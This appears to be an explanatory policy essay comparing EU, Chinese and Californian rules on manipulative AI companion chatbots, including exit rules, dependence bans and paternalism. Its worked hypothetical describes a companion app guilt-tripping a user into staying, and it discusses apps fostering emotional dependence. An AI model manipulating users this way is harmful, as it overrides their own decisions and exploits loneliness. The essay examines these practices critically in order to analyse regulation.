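The European Union's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulative system since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The system must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. Article 5(1)(b) covers AI that exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour, but doesn't mention informed decisions. Both bans apply only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. They apply even if the distortion is the system's effect but not its objective.

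China has gone further with its rules on human-like AI interaction, which took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction, but exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't involve such interaction. The following provisions appear in a full Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), and an English summary, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

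- Article 8 bans pandering to users so excessively that they become dependent, and using psychological manipulation to lead them into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests. It also bans content that draws out private information.
- Article 10 forbids providers to make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence.
- Article 18 requires providers to tell users that they are talking to AI, remind them prominently if they show signs of dependence, and prompt them to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use.
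- Article 19 requires an easy way to leave. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and must not obstruct them by continuing the conversation.

Providers also can't offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. Fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. But the authorities can order a company to stop providing the service, which is a much greater threat to a popular app.

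American rules focus more on children and suicide. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled, and to maintain a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. People injured by a violation can sue, according to Plural Policy (2025). A California Legislature (2025) analysis says the bill aims to address "the emotional manipulation risks posed by companion chatbots", but these duties don't stop a chatbot from making an adult feel guilty.

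Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) adds that California requires operators to remind users they know are minors to take a break every three hours. From January 2027, laws in Oregon and Washington will target messages to minors that simulate abandonment. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they evaluate companion chatbots and limit harm to children and teenagers. Just Security reports that nearly a year later the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

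### One farewell under these rules

Suppose Leo types "I'm off to bed, goodbye" and his companion app replies, "You're leaving already? I'll be so lonely without you." He knows it is a program, but he feels guilty and stays another ten minutes.

| Rule | Does it cover this message? | What might change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5(1)(a) | Probably not, because ten lost minutes are not significant harm | Nightly pleas that ruin his health or isolate him |
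| EU, Article 5(1)(b) | Probably not, for the same reason, and loneliness after a divorce may not be a "specific social situation" | A plea that exploits a child's age and causes significant harm |
| California, SB 243 | No, because he already knows it is a program | A plea that includes a threat of suicide |
| China, Article 8 | Probably not on the strength of one message | A pattern that makes him dependent and damages his relationships |
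| China, Article 19 | Probably, if his goodbye counts as a request to leave | The same plea sent the next morning, when he isn't trying to leave |

The EU ban could apply to harm that builds up over time, which the Act's preamble mentions. Even then, a regulator would have to show that the pleas impaired Leo's ability to make an informed decision, although he knew what the app was and what it was asking him to do. The company might also argue that pleas that emerged from training were not "purposefully" manipulative.

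The Chinese exit rule avoids most of these problems. It requires no proof of harm, guilt or intent, and would also apply to a message like "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The main uncertainty is whether a casual goodbye counts as a request to leave. The rule lists requests made through on-screen controls, voice and keywords, so "goodbye" could well count, but an app might accept only its own exit command.

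Article 8 is harder to interpret. In the versions by City-Yuwa and Latham & Watkins, a provider breaks the rule on dependence only if users' real relationships also suffer. Just Security treats damage to relationships as a separate violation. If the first reading is right, an app could make Leo dependent without breaking this rule as long as he still saw Maya every weekend, though Article 10 would forbid the company from aiming to make him dependent.

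### Paternalism

An adult who enjoys a clingy AI companion may reasonably resent a government that decides she is too attached to it. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) contrasts laws in New York and California with a draft of the Chinese rules. In this account, the American laws let users decide how close they get to an AI system and bear the consequences, except in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese draft starts from the premise that users are vulnerable, and also aims to protect their relationships with other people.

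The objection is much weaker against some rules than others. If an app must stop when Maya says goodbye, the law is enforcing a decision she has already made. If a company must disclose who paid for its advice, she gains information and can still follow the advice. A ban on inducing dependence is more intrusive, because she may want the relationship that officials consider harmful. In Strawson's terms, the officials are taking the objective attitude towards her, treating her as someone to manage.

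A ban is easier to justify for children than for adults, for whom a changeable default would often be better. Apps could use plain goodbyes unless someone asked for dramatic ones, so a person who wanted a jealous vampire character to seize her arm when she left could still have that. Defenders of stricter rules can reply that attachment makes it harder to leave, so what a user chose in the first week may be a poor guide to what they would want a year later. Users should therefore be able to change the setting easily, without having to discuss it with the character.

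### Companions lost to regulation

Rules against dependence can also take away companions that people value. When the Chinese rules took effect, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen shut down the characters that their users had created. *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that both companies cited uncertainty about the rules. According to Just Security, the two apps have roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users, though only some had created a companion. Users had about ten days' notice. Some had modelled their companions on dead relatives and mourned those relatives again. Some parents were relieved by the shutdown.

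This is a serious harm, similar to the grief that followed the changes to Replika and ChatGPT. But the rules don't ban companions for adults, and they explicitly encourage companionship for older people. The companies appear to have removed a feature they could easily do without rather than risk breaking rules whose limits were unclear. ByteDance directed users to a separate companion app, and Just Security reports that smaller apps kept running, so some people may have moved to services that regulators watch less closely.

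Clearer rules could reduce the harm to users. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Chinese rules for imprecise concepts and for relying on a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable. They recommend adding examples to the definitions and taking users' mental state into account. Longer notice before a service closes would also help, since the rules require providers to announce a closure in advance if they can but set no minimum period. The rules also let users copy their chat records, though a transcript may be little comfort to someone who has lost an AI companion.

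### Proving manipulation

Manipulation is difficult to prove, partly because trained readers disagree about which messages are manipulative. It is even harder to prove that a message changed one person's decision. Suppose 40% of users stay when a chatbot simply says goodbye, and 50% stay when it pleads with them. If the plea drives nobody away, it accounts for only one in five of the decisions to stay after a plea. A user who stayed therefore couldn't show that the plea probably caused the decision, even though the company could be confident that its pleas were keeping thousands of people online.

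Regulators can protect people by looking at groups of users. For example, they could require large companies to run randomised comparisons of their chatbots and disclose the results, including those for users who seem especially vulnerable. China already requires providers to submit safety assessments that include how long people use the service, but Just Security points out that emotional dependence isn't a separate category in them. A company might design its tests to find nothing, so independent researchers would need enough access to repeat them.

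Rules about observable behaviour are easier to enforce. For example, an inspector can test whether an app lets people leave by saying goodbye to it 200 times and counting how often it tries to stop her.
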